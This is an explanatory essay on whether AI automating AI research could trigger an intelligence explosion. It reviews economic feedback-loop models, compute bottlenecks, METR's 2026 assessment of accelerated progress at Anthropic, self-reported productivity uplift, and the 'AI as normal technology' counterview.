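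Effort may well have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research, but the rise also suggests that OpenAI's researchers find AI far more useful than they did, which would mean that effort responds more strongly to ability.

Later points probably add more uplift than earlier ones, which an average over all 16 can hide. If uplift had only doubled after 12 points and then doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The 9% average is therefore weak evidence about the present, even if the fourfold figure is right.

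Spending data offer another way to estimate the response. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by the extra running compute that one index point is worth. Older estimates imply that a point is worth about 15% to 30% more running compute. At 30%, running AI would have to take up half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 15%, the response would fall just short even if the whole research budget went to running AI.

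No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to AI agents. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. That would be half of research spending only if each researcher's salary and experiments together cost another $150,000, which is hard to believe. But the average may be much higher than the median, and spending roughly quadrupled in the last weeks of the chart.

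Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The table supports this caution because reasonable inputs give results ranging from a loop far too weak to sustain itself to one that already sustains itself.

### Why full automation might not be enough

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But in the model, progress could slow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last.

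Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how AI research could either speed itself up or slow down. If one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, the same chips can run two such researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. AI does all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

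Forethought's condition for AI research to speed itself up is that the return to research exceeds 1. Cunningham's condition is the same if AI labour is the only input to research and doubling efficiency doubles that labour. He puts the return at exactly 1, so research at a fully automated company would be on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

Eth and Davidson think the return is probably above 1. They estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, even without counting new abilities, and that research effort grows more slowly. For image recognition they cite a return of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, whose *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) supplies much of this evidence, are more guarded. Their best data, for computer chess, gave a return of 0.825. Their 90% intervals for reinforcement learning and linear programming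 run from well below 1 to above 3. They warn that dividing one growth rate by another, as Cunningham and colleagues do, probably overstated the return for chess greatly.

Published estimates for language models are higher, and one is 1.89. Using that figure in Cunningham's formula lowers the threshold from 15% to 8% per index point, just below the rough estimate of 9%. Using the chess figure raises the threshold to 19%. Eth and Davidson are therefore right that a software explosion is plausible, but whether it would "probably" happen depends on which kind of software one uses as a guide.

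They point out that progress could be fast even if it fizzles. Suppose full automation cuts the first doubling to one month. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. They consider this roughly comparable to today's progress from software and growing hardware combined. With a return of 3, the next doublings instead take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

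Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers always equalled one strong one, some number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he therefore argues that AI research would speed itself up only if AI improved fast enough in two ways. AI has to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. It also has to need less computing power to run, because otherwise the same chips would have to cover more tasks without running any more AI workers.

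Both returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for making AI cheaper to run. When he varied all the inputs within their published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though he says this share is not a probability.

Tadepalli's estimated return of 3.45 depends on how fast METR's time horizons grow, not on how long they are. Naam's finding that horizons are far shorter in real work therefore doesn't affect it, but slower growth in real work would. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days. If horizons in real work took more than about 15 months to double, the return would fall below 1. He leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely, and the compute needed for experiments, which could make it less likely.

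### When experiments run out of compute

A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would not have proportionally more chips for testing their ideas. Whether this shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company's compute per worker rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, but each is of limited use without more of the other if it is below 1.

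If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, even unlimited AI labour adds only a limited amount of research effort. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model, it was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments of that size became more expensive because the best models kept growing.

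We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The second ratio of research to training is 27 times the first, though the sources may classify spending differently.

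Forethought responds to the objection about experiments that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This works if small experiments are informative enough. It doesn't help if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, because the company will use the same algorithms to train a more capable model, and a test at nearly full size will then need as much compute as before. AI might also get more out of each experiment. In the TasteVal comparison, Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' result with less than half as much experimental compute, which is some evidence that judgement can substitute for compute.

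Other evidence suggests that AI runs out of easy ideas. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human work. AI agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run published in July, and Mythos 5.2's later success in a restricted form of the contest suggests that agents may now get further before they stall.

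Data could be another bottleneck. Some researchers argue that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering internet text gives only a one-time gain, but AI may be able to produce much of the material used in later training.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute also has a problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that most of these saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's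 language models, made their smallest models only 7.9 times as efficient.

However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with model size. The advantage was about 77-fold when extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, and at least 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels. Together, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating a trend across about a millionfold increase in compute.

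These results are a problem for any forecast that AI progress will accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. Part of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was one idea, the transformer, becoming more valuable as companies bought more compute. A series of ever larger transformers of the latest type becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too.

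New algorithms could still help a company that froze its compute today, because it would already have an enormous amount. An invention as good as the transformer would bring a large gain straight away, though it might be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such ideas can look unimpressive in small tests, which weakens the hope that AI could get around the shortage of compute by running many small experiments.

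Cunningham and his co-authors accept that the usual model is wrong on this point, but suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. AI researchers told to work with fixed compute might look for algorithms that use it better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has shown how much improvement this search would produce.

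### Acceleration without broad ability

For the core feedback loop to work, AI must be good at improving algorithms but need not be good at medicine, law or management. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

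Broad abilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the yearly gain in efficiency by 1.2%, so algorithms accelerate. Suppose also that each 1% rise weakens the effect of algorithms on broad ability by 0.5%. The figure for broad ability is then 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is below 1, so broad ability grows more and more slowly. This could happen if other fields needed data that nobody had collected.

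Since superintelligence requires broad ability, this is the most important gap between the model and the conclusion that proponents want to draw. It makes more precise the doubt about whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly surpass experts in other fields. The economists think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow, and expect it in areas such as software and mathematics. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make progress broader. Whether it would is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model's equations.

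Even narrow acceleration might not last. Any parts of the work that AI can't improve would become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses chips at half their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

The calculation leaves out economic feedback loops, which favour proponents over a longer period. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to still more capable AI. Adding these loops to the model makes acceleration easier to reach, so progress could speed up even if software alone fell short. They work more slowly than the software loop because they require new factories and power stations, which local opposition can hold up. Opponents and other obstacles have stopped $85 billion worth of American data centre projects in three years. The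 economic loops hardly affect whether superintelligence could arrive within months of full automation, but they may matter more than the software loop over twenty years.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have many of the figures that would narrow these ranges. Cunningham and his co-authors ask for data that companies could share without revealing how they build their models:

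| What companies could publish | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve |
| Gains from new algorithms at several scales | Whether algorithms still help when compute is fixed |
| Research staff by seniority and role, and total research spending adjusted for prices | How fast research effort grows |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research | The weight of each input, and how far compute limits automated research |
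| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both | Whether labour can replace compute |
| Randomized trials of the productivity gained from a more capable model | The response of research effort to AI ability |
| AI's results when it works alone on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | AI's independent contribution to research |
| Spending on data | Whether data is a bottleneck |

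Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. It published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings in his model.

Better estimates of efficiency gains should be the first priority. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary enough on their own to move the loop's value from 0.21 to 1.18. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

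A company could also test directly whether the 15% threshold has been reached. It could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, leave the rest with the previous model for a few months, and compare how much the two groups achieve with the same compute. Existing uplift studies mostly compare working with AI to working without it, and that comparison cannot show how much the next index point would add.

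## METR's assessment of AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic began showing METR many of its private figures on the pace of its research, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models. METR never tried those models itself and didn't ask to, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

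### How fast the models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of method. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives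 fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The newer unreleased models make it more likely that progress has sped up for good, rather than jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The difference matters for forecasting because a faster trend can be extended, while a single jump gives no reason to expect another.

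*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, raised two doubts about such measurements. The first was that Mythos might simply be a larger model trained with unusually much compute, in which case progress could later return to a slower pace. METR has since confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The second was that Anthropic may optimize its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. If it had always done this to the same degree, the old and new rates of progress would both be too high, but their ratio would be about right. The ratio would be wrong only if this optimization had increased, which is possible because companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade.

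Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it is hard to interpret. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold throughout. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the total, which can happen without any company growing faster.

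### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

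If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, by itself. This matches the factor of 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Other values within METR's ranges give quite different results:

| Overall pace, compared with before | AI's effect alone if its share is 50% | AI's effect alone if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
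| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 |

Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments is another likely cause. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for testing ideas, they would have made faster progress even without better AI to help them.

METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up so far comes mainly from AI helping people. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested more autonomous contributions could come soon.

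### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cunningham and his co-authors wanted companies to publish much of this. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

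METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Readers therefore have good reason to think the verdict is METR's own, but they can't follow the reasoning behind it. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other competent people might have drawn a different conclusion. This matters most for the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for it are hidden. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the finding that matters most for forecasts, which is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't follow the reasoning for that finding either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

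The verdict is still evidence, partly because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose an outsider thinks METR would have had a 60% chance of reporting a mostly AI-driven doubling if AI had really sped up progress by at least half, and a 15% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an outsider who had put the probability of such a speed-up at 30% would raise it to about 63%. Someone who saw the hidden evidence might change their estimate much more, in either direction.

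Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever, and investors like to hear that progress is speeding up. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, and it admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the team member's work.

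In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have used the report to exaggerate. A company may have an interest in overstating the acceleration, but it may also want to avoid alarming regulators or triggering its own safety commitments, so readers can't correct for Anthropic's interests simply by lowering its estimate.

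### Anthropic's threshold

One of those commitments depends directly on the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
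2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In its share offering documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

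Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the speed-up factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The policy also refers to overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks. But the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so Anthropic could meet it before reaching a factor of 2 if its pace was still rising.

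### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had already published data on its use of AI, up to May 2026, in *When AI builds itself*:

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76% |
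| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold |
| Better next step than a researcher who took a detour | 51%, November 2025 | 64% |

The figures for code show how much work Anthropic has handed to AI, but not how much faster Anthropic is making better models. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck because there is now more code than people can easily review.

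The training program is a fairer test of skill, since a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But the program has a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely in real training.

The last measure concerns judgement, which still comes mostly from people. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can often spot a way around a mistake, but it is still far from choosing better than researchers at their best.

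Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

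Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal even without good judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks leads to faster progress. He notes that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress in science has slowed by most measures. His objection applies to the figures for code, but much less to METR's estimate, which is based on how good the resulting models are. He can still doubt that faster progress on benchmarks will lead to an intelligence explosion.

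### Why self-reported uplift is doubtful

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic reported in 2026 was the median answer of 130 research staff in a March poll. By October the average answer had reached about twelvefold, though this came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji on Slack. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

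The result is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, which is far more capable than the tools in that trial, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. The developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's figure of 12 to about 8. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error, however, and people who now hand whole projects to AI may find it even harder to estimate how long the work would have taken them without it.

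METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data it collected on how AI affects developers. The follow-up suggested a speed-up but had a serious selection problem. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks on which they most wanted its help. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, and if so, the trial underestimated its benefit. As AI gets more useful, trials like this become harder to run and more necessary for checking self-reports.

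METR (2026) found that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, gave little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk was low, so it had an interest in a low number. For an earlier model, Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, quoted in a LessWrong post by the user wunan, suspected that these figures were inflated.

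People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict reading, in which AI is as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt, its author, thought at the time that AI was very unlikely to be this useful. Someone who used to spend half the day writing code, and now writes it four times as fast, does only 1.6 times as much work overall.

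### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra reaches a high figure for uplift by a different route. If AI has doubled the pace of progress as a whole, she argues, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Her argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Progress in AI is now about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main cause.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase.
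3. Researchers' labour and the compute for experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms.
4. The compute for experiments has not started to grow faster.
5. Each new improvement takes more work to find than the last.

Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total raises it from two units to four. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

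If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. With the same number of chips, researchers would therefore have to work four times as fast to double the pace of progress, and nine times as fast to triple it. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in their work would have to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months it would need to be roughly tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

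She imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would be far more valuable than hiring nine more people for every researcher, since ten people working together rarely achieve ten times as much as one.

The calculation greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and we leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the results are:

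| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

All of these overall paces lie within the range that METR would not find surprising. The result also depends on the weight given to labour. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 27 times as much labour if that weight were one-third, and about five times as much if it were two-thirds.

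Tadepalli's suggestion about experiments would lower the figure. Suppose algorithms are improving three times as fast and labour and experiments count equally, but Anthropic also has three times as much compute for experiments as the old trend would have given it. Researchers would then need to be only three times as fast, instead of nine times.

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because emoji polls are unreliable and the calculation could easily have given three or 25. But even the low figures in the table would mean AI had become a major part of AI research.

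### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", but she does not say the compounding is certain to continue.

A simple calculation shows how the time could be so short. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If every further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. As in Solomonoff's argument, progress would become infinite in a finite time, here twelve months, so AI would pass superintelligence before then.

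The answer depends almost entirely on how much each step adds to the pace:

| Change in pace after each two years' worth of progress | Months needed for the next three steps | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6, 3, 1.5 | 1 year |
| Rises by half | 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 2 years |
| Rises by a fifth | 10, 8.3, 6.9 | 5 years |
| Stays the same | 12, 12, 12 | Never |

We cannot tell from METR's data which row is right, because the comparison is between one earlier pace and one recent pace, and all four rows are consistent with it. The right row depends on the strength of the feedback loop that Cunningham and his co-authors tried to measure.

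The extrapolation may fail because, by Cotra's own argument, the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so a rise from 10 to 20 would not mean that progress had doubled again. Compute for experiments also limits progress. If labour and experiments contribute equally, making researchers 100 times as fast without adding chips makes algorithmic progress only ten times as fast.

The extrapolation would also fail if the bottleneck became work that AI can't yet do, such as choosing research directions, or if the gains stayed within well-specified tasks.

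Mowshowitz describes how several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading METR's assessment. The most extreme extrapolation, in which the pace doubles with each step, can be tested within the coming year. If it is right, Anthropic should make another two years' worth of progress by April 2027. At the present pace, the same progress would take until October.

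## The view of AI as normal technology

Even if AI keeps speeding up its own research, as METR's figures suggest it might, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect it to take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite the enormous changes both brought. They published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, and it soon became the best-known alternative to that scenario.

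Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into applications, such as a code editor with a built-in model. Finally, people and organizations have to adopt the applications, which usually means changing how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and AI has little effect on the economy until the last one.

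"AI as Normal Technology" argues that progress in methods is limited because AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has dominated it for most of the last ten years. The paper cites an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is the weakest part of its case, because AI has improved enormously without anyone replacing the transformer. The field can evidently progress fast with few new central ideas.

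The argument for limits on applications is more convincing. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. But that loop took over two decades, because no company could safely speed it up by putting vast numbers of half-tested cars on the road. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

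Tests can miss problems that appear in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly copying doctors' conclusions.

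Adoption can take longer still. Electricity did little for factories' productivity until almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, when owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI raised output by about a quarter in the hours when people used it. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users turned to its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them.

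These figures are old, and adoption has sped up since. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies was growing eightfold a year in 2026, and customers wouldn't keep paying for tools they never used. Fast growth in spending is still compatible with the view of AI as normal technology, because factories also bought electric motors long before they reorganized around them.

### Power and intelligence

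Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but people can now alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have improved. By this measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. They argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

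Narayanan told the podcast Hard Fork, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that an AI's power comes partly from the setting where people use it, and that people control this setting. For example, an AI could design an excellent drug, but a regulator would still have to approve it before anyone took it.

This view is useful for thinking about how AI will affect society, but it doesn't help much in judging whether superintelligence is near. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs intellectual tasks, not by what people allow it to do with the results. A machine that could only print its answers in a locked room would have little power, but it would still be a superintelligence if it greatly outperformed every expert.

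The comparison with people who use AI has another weakness. A person can always copy the AI's answers, so the pair should do at least as well as the AI alone, however little the person contributes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than copy the machine's moves. If every intellectual task became like chess, people with AI would still match AI alone, even though superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have arrived. So we need to know how much the person adds, and in how many fields.

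*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to picture chief executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The post argues that such systems would have to think roughly as generally as people do, and that nobody would call this normal. If that reading of the interview is fair, the future Narayanan pictures includes something close to human-level AI.

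### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where speed gives machines a decisive advantage. They make the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it won't outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

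"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about forecasting on irreducible error, which remains even when a forecaster makes perfect use of the available information. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a probability of exactly 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. A superintelligence with the same evidence could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01. If trained teams are already this close to the limit, extra intelligence will hardly improve their forecasts.

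Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for their forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on training and tools as well as biology, and that the limit moves when, for instance, pollsters collect better data. They answered the point about evolution but gave no evidence that trained teams are near the limit, which has to be measured.

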